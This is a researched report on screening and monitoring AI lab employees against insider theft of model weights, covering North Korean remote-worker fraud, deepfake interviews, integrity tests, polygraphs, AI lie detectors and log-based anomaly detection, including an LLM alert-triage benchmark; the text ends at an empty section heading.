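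On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced an indictment, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices. The FBI said the operation had produced charges against 14 people and reached more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Prosecutors allege that the group held jobs at more than 70 companies from 2019 to 2025, earned about $3 million and used the names of more than 25 identity-theft victims (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). That averages only about $43,000 per company, so many of the jobs were probably short. The employers included cybersecurity organisations (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

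Other cases are of similar size. Two Americans who ran laptop farms helped workers use at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 companies, bringing in over $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. A Ukrainian who sold stolen identities received 60 months in prison for a scheme that reached 40 companies, according to the department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. These figures cover only the schemes that investigators found, which are an unknown share of the total.

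North Korean IT workers mostly want wages, but they would still be dangerous inside an AI lab. Most are ordered to record their screens as proof of their daily work, so they almost always take data out of the company, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). One working as an engineer could leak a lab's code and research plans without trying to copy its weights.

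As employers have improved their checks, the schemes have changed. The FBI says that North Korean workers now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, verify identities, and give fingerprints and urine samples. They also rent social-media accounts with years of genuine history. If the helper applies under their own name, the ID card is real, the face matches it, and the court search finds nothing. A more accurate document checker wouldn't help, because the software has correctly identified someone who won't be doing the work.

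Employers can check again after hiring that the same person is doing the work, and can hand over laptops in person. A single meeting may not be enough. According to Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting impostors, agencies from 11 countries warned in July 2026 that stand-ins might attend interviews or meet the employer face to face. Working on site every day would be much harder to fake, so labs that keep sensitive jobs in the office have an advantage over fully remote employers.

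The FBI says that no single sign reliably identifies these workers. It recommends combining weak signs, such as remote-control software on a work laptop and frequent changes of bank account or address. It also warns of an unusually high risk of false positives, and says that filtering by name can block qualified applicants and hurt victims of identity theft. ITPro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises* reports that, in earlier guidance, the bureau noted that fake applicants often claim to have studied outside the United States, but many real AI researchers have done so. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, advises employers to apply the same checks to everyone in similar roles and to record objective signs, such as a request to send a laptop to an unexpected address.

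Frontier labs attract fake applicants too. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. In that sentence, Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, whether North Korea sent them or whether any were hired. Companies list such risks in filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic describes this one as something that has already happened.

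### Deepfakes in job interviews

A deepfake is video, audio or an image that someone has made or altered with AI. In an interview, an applicant can use face-swapping software to look like the person on a stolen identity card. The FBI warned employers about this in January 2025.

Deepfake detectors do well on familiar test videos and much worse on new material. On a collection of deepfakes that circulated in 2024, the leading commercial detector had judged 82% of the material correctly, and three free models had managed 61% to 69%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one approach to 81% by tuning it better. Fakes have improved since then, and detectors that had scored above 90 out of 100 on an older test did worse on *DF26* (2026), which is built from AI-generated video. Both people and software had particular trouble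 with videos that AI had generated from a still image.

None of these tests reproduces a job interview, where an employer has an hour of footage and can ask the applicant to turn sideways or pass a hand across their face, which should make a face swap easier to detect. But video calls are often blurry, and all 19 face-swap detectors compared in *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) depend on finding and following the face accurately. An 18% error rate would also be far too high for rejecting applicants automatically.

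An impostor may be able to use real footage instead of a deepfake. In a separate North Korean scheme aimed at cryptocurrency workers, hackers secretly recorded people on webcam and replayed the footage in fake meetings to fool those people's contacts. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) reports that agents seized more than 900 such videos. A detector that looks for AI-generated faces could pass this footage because the faces are real. Checking the equipment might work better in some cases. According to Otto, the security company CrowdStrike reported that North Korean workers had disguised video capture cards (which feed in pictures from another device) as ordinary webcams and reused the same disguised device in several jobs.

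### Which insiders these checks can catch

Identity and history checks work best against people who have something false or damaging on record. They can catch an applicant with a forged ID card or an invented degree, and sometimes one who has hidden a conviction or a foreign business. They are therefore useful against planted agents, particularly those who apply in large numbers with poor cover stories.

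AI identity and history checks are much weaker against a planted agent who applies under their own name. An intelligence service could approach a talented student, wait for them to graduate and encourage them to apply to a lab. The degree, referees and publications would all be genuine. The applicant would be hiding only their agreement with the service, which neither side had recorded anywhere a search could reach.

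Screening before hiring cannot catch an employee whom someone recruits later, because there is nothing yet to find. Nisos' *From Hiring Risk to Insider Risk* (2026) argues from such cases that employers should keep looking for signs of risk after hiring. Nisos sells that service, but the argument is sound within limits. A repeated search could find a new company or a lawsuit, but it would probably miss a private job offer, a threat to a relative or a cryptocurrency payment, because these may leave no record that an employer can search.

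## Can personality tests or lie detectors pick out a future thief?

Record checks show what someone has already done, but most known insiders who did harm turned to it after joining. Employers have tried personality tests and lie detectors to judge what a person might do later. Retailers have given honesty tests to job applicants for decades, which has let researchers compare applicants' scores with their behaviour once hired. The scores modestly predict general bad behaviour at work, but only weakly predict the thefts that employers detect.

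### How an integrity test works

An integrity test is a questionnaire for predicting theft and other harmful behaviour at work. Sackett's *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection* traces the early tests to the polygraph industry of the 1960s and 1970s.

Overt tests ask directly about stealing. An applicant might estimate how many employees steal, say how harshly an employer should punish them, or admit to past thefts. The assumption is that thieves see theft as common, easy and excusable. Personality-based tests hide their purpose by asking about subjects such as dependability, thrill-seeking and trouble with authority. The answers are turned into a score for general reliability.

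Conditional reasoning tests look like logic puzzles. In one question, applicants read that American cars have become more reliable and choose an explanation. They can answer that carmakers used to know less about building reliable cars, or that carmakers used to build bad cars on purpose to sell spare parts. In theory, people who choose the cynical answer are quicker to see hostility in others and to use it as an excuse for their own behaviour.

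### What the scores predict

The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) pooled 665 validity coefficients from more than 180 studies and other sources, mostly in retail and other service industries. A journal published the work in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies that met stricter standards. The table gives the coefficients without their signs.

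| Analysis | What researchers compared with the test score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ones and colleagues, overt tests | Applicants' own admissions of theft | 0.42 |
| Ones and colleagues, overt tests | Theft detected after hiring | 0.13 |
| Ones and colleagues, overt tests | Misconduct of any kind detected after hiring | 0.39 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues, all tests | Misconduct that people admitted | 0.42 |
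| Van Iddekinge and colleagues, all tests | Misconduct that other people reported | 0.11 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues, all tests | Misconduct in employee records | 0.15 |

The coefficients for admitted misconduct are probably too high. In the studies that Ones and colleagues pooled, people took the test and made their admissions at about the same time. Both sets of answers depend on how frank a person is and how much they want to look good, so the two will agree even if neither predicts anything. Among existing employees, the correlation between overt tests and admitted misconduct reached 0.99. No questionnaire predicts behaviour that well, so the test and the admissions were probably measuring almost the same thing.

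The coefficient of 0.13 for detected theft is probably too low, because employers don't catch every thief. A thief who scores badly and never gets caught counts as evidence against the test. But Ones and colleagues calculated that even if theft records were very unreliable, correcting for this would raise the coefficient only to about 0.20.

The two teams disagreed sharply about each other's methods. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, objected that the later team had used an incomplete database and had counted some scales that weren't integrity tests. Test publishers, who had a commercial interest in the answer, defended their products in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). The later meta-analysis had found that publishers' own studies gave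 a coefficient of 0.27 for job performance, against 0.12 in other studies. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, replied that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their standards.

Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, could not explain the gap between the two teams' estimates because neither team had documented them in enough detail. The dispute matters less for theft than for other misconduct. The teams' estimates for employer-recorded misconduct in general are 0.39 and 0.15, but the older team's estimate for detected theft is only 0.13.

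Later work lowered the estimates for job performance too. Existing staff usually vary less than applicants, which can make a test look weaker than it is, so researchers adjust their coefficients upwards. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that these adjustments had often been much too large. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put the coefficient between integrity tests and job performance at 0.31, down from 0.41. The coefficient varied so much between workplaces that it would be below 0.05 in about one in ten of them.

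To see what these coefficients mean in practice, suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants would steal and get caught if hired. If test scores and the tendency to steal both follow a bell curve, the 50 thieves would be spread as follows.

| Coefficient | Thieves in the lower-scoring half | Thieves in the lowest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a useless test) | 25 | 5 |
| 0.13 (detected theft) | 30 | 8 |
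| 0.42 (admitted theft) | 41 | 16 |

If the correlation between test scores and theft is 0.13, about 6% of low scorers and 4% of high scorers would steal. In a pool of 1,000 applicants that included 50 future thieves, a company that rejected the lowest-scoring tenth would turn away 92 honest people and eight thieves. The other 42 thieves would still be in the pool.

Ones and colleagues reply that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject honest people anyway, and that any valid test will reject fewer of them than random selection would. This is a good argument for a supermarket with many applicants. But Sackett points out that an employer can only be so selective. A shop that picks cashiers for honesty has less room to pick them for speed. A lab has even less room, because few people can train a frontier model. The argument also fails for existing staff, because a lab that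 tests them doesn't have to remove anyone.

Ones and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.68 with misconduct for complex jobs, against 0.43 for simple ones, which might encourage labs. However, the figure for complex jobs comes from only 2,246 people and mixes admitted with detected misconduct, so it may be inflated in the same way as the other figures based on admissions.

### Can applicants fake the answers?

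According to Sackett, people score substantially better on both overt and personality-based tests when researchers tell them to fake their answers. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Defense Department, cites research suggesting that 24% to 50% of real job applicants deliberately distort their answers.

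Personality tests have some predictive value among real applicants on average, even though applicants have every reason to fake their answers. But a lab is worried about a few unusual applicants. A planted agent has a stronger motive than most to hide any bad trait, and may have been trained to do so. If one such person fakes perfectly, the average correlation between test scores and behavior will hardly change. Conditional reasoning tests are harder to fake, but only until the applicant works out what they measure. An applicant who takes any of these tests at home can also ask a chatbot which answers an employer would like.

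Some clinical questionnaires include scales that detect implausibly virtuous answers, and Baweja and colleagues recommend using them. Another solution is to have a clinician interview and score each person. One such procedure, the only one they found that was designed for security, takes three to three and a half hours per person. That would be expensive for a whole company, but if a lab followed RAND's suggestion and let no more than 20 people copy the weights, a clinician could assess them all in about 70 hours. The cost would then matter less than whether the assessment could identify a thief.

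### Screening lab staff for "dark" traits

Some people who worry about AI risk want labs to look for particular personality traits. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 forum post, recommends screening new hires for "dark" traits such as deceitfulness, emotional coldness and aggressiveness, but acknowledges that this is impractical because employees can mask such traits, especially during hiring. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* proposes measures that are harder to game and lists staff at AI labs among the people to test. It suggests starting at smaller AI companies before frontier labs.

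The traits in question usually include narcissism, psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of empathy or remorse) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Studies have linked them to bad behaviour at work. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, pooled data on 49,350 people and found more misconduct among those who scored higher on psychopathy. Forsyth et al. gave 470 people personality questionnaires and asked how likely they would be to commit espionage, sabotage or fraud in three imagined situations. Psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism each correlated at about 0.5 with stated willingness to commit these acts.

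The correlation of 0.5 in the study by Forsyth et al. is between trait scores and statements of intent, both supplied by the same people. It would be very high for a test that predicted real crimes, but nobody in the study stole anything. The problem with admitted theft is worse here, because people were describing crimes they had only imagined. A callous person may also be more willing to tell a researcher that they would commit fraud than a kinder person who is equally likely to do it.

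Baweja and colleagues note that much of the research on real insiders consists of case studies, often with psychological assessments made after the person was caught. An assessor who knows that someone was a spy can easily find narcissism in their past. Even if such traits are linked to insider attacks, most people who have them never attack their employer. Baweja and colleagues concluded that psychologically screening all Defense Department applicants would be "premature". However, all nine experts they interviewed favoured screening more people than the department did then, and the report recommends starting with the highest-risk positions.

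### What nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories decided

Nuclear plants do test personality. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required psychological screening since the 1990s for anyone who enters a plant's protected areas without an escort. NRC's *Access Authorization* lists this screening alongside criminal, credit and education checks and drug tests. Supervisors must also watch for changes in behaviour that could mean someone's performance is impaired. The current rule, in eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, requires the assessment to include a standard personality test and a psychologist to interview anyone whose results raise concern. In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed making the commission's security rules, including those on access, less prescriptive.

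The US Department of Energy goes further for people who work with or guard material for nuclear weapons. At one site that Baweja and colleagues describe, applicants have a clinical interview, cognitive tests and a questionnaire about mental illness, and employees see a psychologist every year. These programmes look largely for instability, addiction and poor judgement, which are dangerous near a reactor or a warhead even in someone who means no harm. An AI lab has less reason to worry about a researcher who is unstable but not malicious, so the nuclear example supports testing less than it seems to.

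Experts on dangerous pathogens were more sceptical. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory, had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. He died before any trial. The government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, then considered whether everyone who handled dangerous pathogens should go through a reliability programme like the nuclear ones, which can include psychological evaluations and polygraphs. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) found "very little evidence" that many of the extra assessments could detect insider threats. The board advised against a national programme, which it thought could drive good scientists out of the field.

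The board also explained why germs are harder to guard than nuclear material. Plutonium comes in fixed quantities that someone can count, but a thief can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample. Weights are similar because copying them leaves the original in place, which makes a theft harder to notice. Labs therefore have more reason to find out whom they can trust, but the tests are no better at identifying those people.

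The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) explained that if fewer than one person in 1,000 is a threat, a screening test has to be extremely accurate to be useful, and that no such test existed. The council also warned that an unfair or intrusive process could create resentment among the people being screened. The existing check, which looked at criminal records, mental-health commitments and terrorist links rather than personality, had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won.

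The Ivins case supports a different kind of check, which is to review a person's existing records. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists who had studied his medical records found a long history of mental illness that should have kept him away from anthrax. The Army could have obtained records that already contained this information. A personality test might also have found something, but the more obvious failure was that nobody followed up the records.

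### Can AI read personality from text, video or faces?

AI tools are meant to measure personality without a questionnaire, which would make the results harder to fake. Developers usually train them to reproduce people's questionnaire scores or human interviewers' impressions. They therefore usually judge a tool by how closely its scores match these, but a close match is weak evidence that the tool can predict who will steal.

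| Source of the inference | People studied | Correlation with their questionnaire scores |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook "likes" | 86,220 | 0.56 |
| Facebook posts, read by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1,000 | 0.29 |
| Photographs of faces | 12,447 | 0.24 |

The first row comes from Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), who found that software's judgements matched the questionnaires more closely than those of people's friends, which had a correlation of 0.49 with them. Peters and Matz (2024) tested the language models without training them for the task. Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on the photographs. All three studied volunteers who had nothing to gain from a better score. An applicant to a lab could clean up a social-media account before applying, much as they could fake answers to a questionnaire.

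Correlations also shrink when software predicts theft indirectly, by estimating an honesty score. Suppose the software's estimate has a correlation of 0.3 with the honesty score, and the honesty score has a correlation of 0.13 with detected theft. If the software's estimate contains no other information about theft, its correlation with detected theft will be 0.3 × 0.13, or about 0.04. Software could do better by learning directly from the behaviour of thieves, but that would require data on many of them.

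Job interviews give software more information to analyze. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2022) trained models on the words, voices and expressions of 1,073 people in mock video interviews and tested them on interviews from other samples. Models trained to reproduce interviewers' ratings worked moderately well and predicted some academic results, but those trained to predict people's own questionnaire answers showed little sign of reliability or validity. Software can also respond to irrelevant details. In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a commercial product and found that a bookshelf in the background or a pair of glasses changed a person's scores.

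Fewer studies test AI personality scores against real behaviour, and most of those concern careers. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) extracted personality scores from photographs of about 96,000 business-school graduates and found that the scores predicted pay and job changes to some extent. But an employer's reaction to a face can affect pay, so this doesn't show that the software measured character. Sackett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was not yet enough evidence to compare AI-scored interviews and essays with older selection methods.

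Security specialists have proposed using similar software on existing staff. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* (2025) summarises a paper in which the Intelligence and National Security Alliance recommends analysing employees' messages and social-media posts for signs of stress and hostility. The alliance also calls for more work to validate such tools. Validating them is hard. *Identifying at-risk employees* (Greitzer, Kangas and colleagues, 2010) describes earlier software that rated employees' risk from signs such as stress and disgruntlement. Its ratings agreed with those of managers and human-resources staff, but this shows only that the software could copy these professionals' judgement, and they could all have been wrong about who would steal.

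### How accurate is a polygraph?

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. Fear and anger also affect these measurements, so a change in them is not in itself a sign of lying. In the most common method, the examiner compares reactions to relevant questions, such as "Did you copy the file?", with reactions to vaguer comparison questions that make almost anyone uneasy, such as "Have you ever betrayed someone who trusted you?" The theory is that a guilty person will react more to the relevant questions, and an innocent person more to the comparison questions.

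*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report by the US National Research Council, reviewed 57 studies that met its minimum standards. In these studies, polygraph tests distinguished liars from honest people at rates well above chance. The median accuracy index in laboratory studies was 0.86, which means that if an examiner tested one liar and one honest person, the liar's results would look more deceptive 86% of the time. The percentage of people classified correctly is a separate figure that depends on how strong a reaction the examiner treats as a lie.

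Most of the polygraph studies asked about a specific event, such as a mock theft in a laboratory. Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know whether anything has happened and has to ask broad questions about espionage or mishandled secrets. The National Research Council judged that the polygraph was almost certainly less accurate for screening. It also warned that people could learn countermeasures, such as controlling their breathing or causing themselves pain during comparison questions. According to the council, even a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, set to catch eight of ten spies among 10,000 employees, would also flag about 1,600 loyal ones.

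Unaided people do much worse at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled studies with more than 24,000 judges. The judges correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Professionals such as police officers were no better than students. A hiring manager who feels sure that a candidate is honest therefore has little reason to trust that feeling, which is part of the appeal of using a machine instead.

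### How accurate are AI lie detectors?

AI lie detectors often beat human judges on material like their training data. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) collected statements from 1,640 people about their plans, some true and some invented. Their software classified 69% correctly. When people could overrule the software completely, accuracy dropped to about chance. Letting them adjust its results within limits did not improve on the software alone. This suggests that labs can't rely on a human reviewer to correct the software's mistakes, at least if the reviewer has only the same statement to go on.

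Language models trained to detect lies do worse when the subject changes. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) trained FLAN-T5, a small language model from Google, on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. It classified about 79% of statements correctly when trained on all three kinds, but did little better than guessing when trained on two and tested on the third. It had apparently learned how people lie about particular subjects, such as their opinions on abortion, but nothing general about lying. A lab would face the same problem, because it has no collection of true and false statements by people who were planning to steal weights.

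Larger models can judge whether someone is lying without special training, but their judgments may be heavily biased. Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments in which AI models took the place of human judges. In one set of interviews, the AI judges identified 86% of lies but only about 20% of truths. If half the statements were lies, the overall accuracy would be about 53%. A lab that used such a model would catch many liars, but it would also wrongly accuse about 80% of the people who told the truth. Newer models may do better, but showing this would require testing them on people who had a real reason to lie and whose true answers were known.

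Software that looks for lies in video doesn't solve the problem of finding future thieves. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2015) tested theirs on 121 clips from real trials, where the stakes were high, and it was about 75% accurate. But they had to rely largely on verdicts and police evidence to decide who had lied, and a model trained on so few clips can learn to recognise particular speakers or courtrooms rather than signs of lying.

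The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a project to test an automated interviewer that looked for deception in travellers' faces. Its developers reported about 75% accuracy in an experiment in which around 30 people acted out honest and dishonest roles. A reporter from The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian–Hungarian border in 2019 and answered honestly, but it judged four of her 16 answers to be false. Both tests were too small to show how often the system would be wrong when used on the public.

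### Why a test for petty theft may miss a spy

Even a test that predicted ordinary misconduct well might fail to predict theft of model weights. Most of the misconduct in these studies is lateness, absence, rule-breaking and stealing from shops. People who do these things tend to be impulsive or careless. A spy may have to be patient, punctual and well organised to avoid getting caught, and would score well on a test that rewards those qualities.

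Integrity tests can be much less predictive when the target is narrower. Ones and colleagues report a coefficient for overt tests of 0.39 for all detected misconduct, but only 0.13 for theft alone. They suspect that the tests measure general conscientiousness rather than a tendency to steal. Espionage is a much narrower target than theft, and nobody has tested enough future spies to calculate a coefficient for it. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* notes that spy cases are rare events within an extremely diverse set of insider problems.

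Thieves also have different motives, so a test that found every greedy or callous person in a lab would still miss someone who leaks for reasons of conscience, or an employee whose relatives a foreign government has threatened. It might well miss Linwei Ding, whose ambition to run his own company would have looked like a strength in most job interviews.

According to the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, insiders commonly commit smaller offences before a major one, so a test for the smaller offences might give early warning. But that finding comes from looking back at people who went on to do serious harm. Judging whether minor misconduct is a useful warning also requires knowing how many people break minor rules and never do anything worse. Many of Ding's colleagues at Google swiped badges for one another, for instance, and none of them is known to have been hiding a theft.

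### Do tests deter thieves or make them confess?

The best defence of these tests is that they can be useful without being accurate. A dishonest applicant may stay away from a company that uses a polygraph, and a nervous one may confess before the test starts. Unlike a suspicious polygraph chart, an admission also gives the employer something to investigate.

Experiments support the claim that lie detectors prompt confessions. Psychologists have often connected volunteers to a fake machine and told them it could detect lies. Roese and Jamieson (1993) pooled 31 published studies of this trick and found that it made people moderately more willing to admit to embarrassing attitudes and behaviour. The effect depends on believing in the machine, but an intelligence service can tell its agent that polygraphs make mistakes, and anyone else can read this online. Volunteers who admit to a prejudice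 also risk much less than an employee who admits to working for a foreign government.

Deterrence is harder to test, because nobody can count the people who would have stolen but decided not to apply. The National Research Council accepted in 2003 that polygraph programmes might deter some people and produce admissions, but it found little scientific evidence of how large these effects were. Some shops reported smaller stock losses after introducing integrity tests, but Ones and colleagues did not consider these reports convincing evidence on their own that the tests could pick out dishonest applicants. Deterrence would explain the smaller losses equally well, but so might other changes made at the same time, such as new cameras or more careful stock counts.

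A test can also make an employer less careful. The National Research Council cites a warning from American occupational psychologists that theft could rise if a company introduces an integrity test, assumes it has solved the problem and stops using video surveillance. A lab might similarly let more people copy the weights because they had all passed a test.

A lab that mainly wants admissions can skip the lie detector and have staff declare outside jobs, foreign payments and approaches from recruiters on a signed form, then check the answers. Most American employers can't legally require a polygraph anyway. A planted agent would lie on the form, just as they would in a polygraph test, but finding an undeclared company would give the lab firmer grounds for withdrawing access than a poor honesty score.

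## Can AI spot a thief from what people do at work?

Unlike a personality test or a lie detector, activity monitoring can point an investigator to a particular login or file transfer. In a test at Google, the company's monitoring could find three or four of 15 employees who posed as thieves. It flagged people who opened files outside their normal work, but a researcher who steals model weights may be copying files they use every day.

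### From logs to a risk score

A monitoring system starts with logs. The commercial system in *AI-Driven IRM* (Koli, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) collects logins, file access, and activity on devices and in workplace software such as Microsoft Teams. A lab would add badge records, jobs on its computing clusters, and reads from the storage that holds its weights. Software then turns each person's day into a set of numbers, such as how many files they copied to a USB drive. *Detecting insider threats in a real corporate database*, an early report on a system funded by the American military research agency DARPA, defined more than 100 such measures.

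The simplest way to score a day's activity is to add up points. In an example from Koli and colleagues, a junior employee moves five files at night, from an unknown network address, on a device that the company doesn't manage. The files add 20 points, and the hour, the address and the device add five each, for a total of 35. The system multiplies this by 1.1 because the employee has few privileges, which gives 38.5. The alert threshold is 30. A researcher moving files late at night on a personal laptop in a hotel could trigger the same alert.

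The same system multiplies an administrator's score by between 0.5 and 0.9, presumably because administrators do unusual things for good reasons. An administrator who moved the five files would score between 17.5 and 31.5, which would probably not trigger an alert. This discount would be dangerous at a lab, where some administrators can copy the weights.

More advanced systems learn what is normal by comparing people with their own past behavior and with colleagues in similar jobs. Both comparisons can fail. Linwei Ding took copious notes from his first day at Google, so heavy note-taking would have looked normal for him. Someone with a unique job has no useful peer group.

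An autoencoder can score how far a day's activity departs from normal. It is a neural network that compresses the day's numbers into a shorter summary and then rebuilds them from it. After training on ordinary days, it rebuilds strange combinations of numbers much less accurately than familiar ones. The risk score is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the real and rebuilt numbers. In the invented example below, each number shows how many standard deviations above their average an engineer's activity was that day.

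| Measure | Busy day: real | Busy day: rebuilt | Odd day: real | Odd day: rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs run | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Data read from weight storage | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Hours worked late | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Reconstruction error | | 0.09 | | 1.97 |

The engineer read the same amount of data on both days. The odd day scores about 22 times higher because heavy reading usually goes with running extra jobs, and the engineer ran no extra jobs that day. A fixed limit on reading would have treated the two days alike. But the score measures only how unusual a day was, and the engineer might have been making a backup.

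### How a language model reads the alerts

A language model can do some of the work of deciding which alerts matter. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on 51 days of records from a simulated company. Each model read the records a week at a time and picked out employees who showed at least two warning signs. It then received the full timeline and chat messages for each person it had picked, and classified them as innocent, suspicious or a likely threat, citing records as evidence.

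All ten models identified both the disgruntled employee and the malicious one. But during a period before any misconduct began, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 of 48 innocent employees, while most of the others flagged one.

In another part of the test, the malicious employee tricked a colleague over the phone, then logged in to the colleague's account. Every model connected the call to the login, but eight of the ten still treated the victim as a suspect. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him, on the grounds that he had kept working normally from his own device that day. Models have improved since, and one simulated company with three wrongdoers is too small a test to rank them. The mistake is still serious for a lab, because outsiders who want its weights may well steal an employee's login.

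### Adding grievance, debt and tone

Some systems also consider signs of a person's mood or circumstances. DARPA's project included a detector called "Rager", which looked for outbursts of strong or threatening language in emails and chats that coincided with other unusual activity. A lab could also include new debts or lawsuits found through continuous vetting. The idea is that if two people send the same large file, investigators should start with the one who is angry or short of money.

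Evidence that these signals help is weak. Noever (2019) compared 88 machine-learning methods on the CERT dataset, a collection of simulated office logs from Carnegie Mellon University, and concluded that employee sentiment was important for prediction. But the dataset's creators had programmed much of the simulated staff's behaviour. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer explain that they gave each simulated employee a level of job satisfaction, which affected punctuality. In one of their scenarios, an employee loses colleagues to layoffs, becomes angry, starts keeping irregular hours and uploads documents to Dropbox. Software that links unhappiness to theft in such data may only have found a pattern that the creators put there.

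The messages are an even poorer guide. Glasser and Lindauer chose words by topic, and later whole sentences, to assemble them. They warned that testing sentiment analysis would require a different approach.

A careful thief can also control their tone. In Flynt's simulation, the disgruntled employee wrote passive-aggressive messages, while the malicious one deliberately kept a neutral tone. Two of the ten models detected the disgruntled employee's change in tone but missed the malicious employee's. At a lab, a tone detector might instead flag people like the OpenAI staff who complained for years about weak security.

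### Why scores on the CERT data are too high

Most published detectors have been tested on the CERT data, which covers about 18 months at an imaginary company. Experts inserted the thefts by hand. The share of insiders varies greatly between releases of the data, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025) and *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020).

| Release | Staff | Insiders | Accuracy of software that clears everyone |
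|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 93% |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 95% |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 99.9% |

The best methods in Noever's comparison were over 98% accurate, but software that never flagged anyone would be more accurate than that on release 6.2.

Researchers therefore often report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and is low if either is low. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on the CERT data. The average fell to 0.83 on a new set of logs, in which AI agents played the staff of three small organisations and carried out 15 types of attack. The detectors also did much worse when conditions changed between training and testing.

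The CERT data is easy partly because it contains so few kinds of theft that a detector can do well by recognising just those. Glasser and Lindauer wrote the scenarios individually and had to extend their software for each, so they produced only a few distinct scenarios. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017) reports an experiment on release 6.2 in which all the malicious activity amounted to 47 days of individual employees' work.

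The simulated innocent employees are also too predictable. Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they chose most of their settings ad hoc, and their logs were much cleaner than the real ones DARPA's researchers later used. Real staff change projects, forget passwords and do things for reasons no simulation includes, all of which can cause false alarms.

Training and test data can contain clues to the answers. Some researchers make extra copies of the rare malicious examples before splitting their data into training and test sets. Near-duplicates of test cases then end up in the training set, a mistake that *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls the most common in the field. Flynt's benchmark contains a more obvious clue. When its thief moves an archive out of the company, the record includes the date the theft began, which no real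 log would contain.

*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) shows how much the proportion of malicious activity can affect a result. One language model scored short stretches of activity from the CERT dataset on 17 warning signs, such as unusual USB use, and another read the scores in order and labelled each stretch. The researchers had chosen the warning signs to cover the dataset's documented scenarios. They tested the system on 9,571 stretches, all from known thieves' logs, and 46% were malicious.

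The best version that Alghamdi and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 64%, while software that called every stretch malicious would have scored 63%. The best version did find some signal, but only 49% of the stretches it flagged were malicious, and they acknowledge that this share would be lower on ordinary company logs. Another version wrongly flagged 87% of the innocent stretches.

Other researchers have used more realistic proportions of threats. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used a language model to write logs in which 1% of entries were threats. That is still about 77 times the share in CERT release 5.2, where roughly one action in 7,750 is malicious.

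### Thieves inserted into real company data

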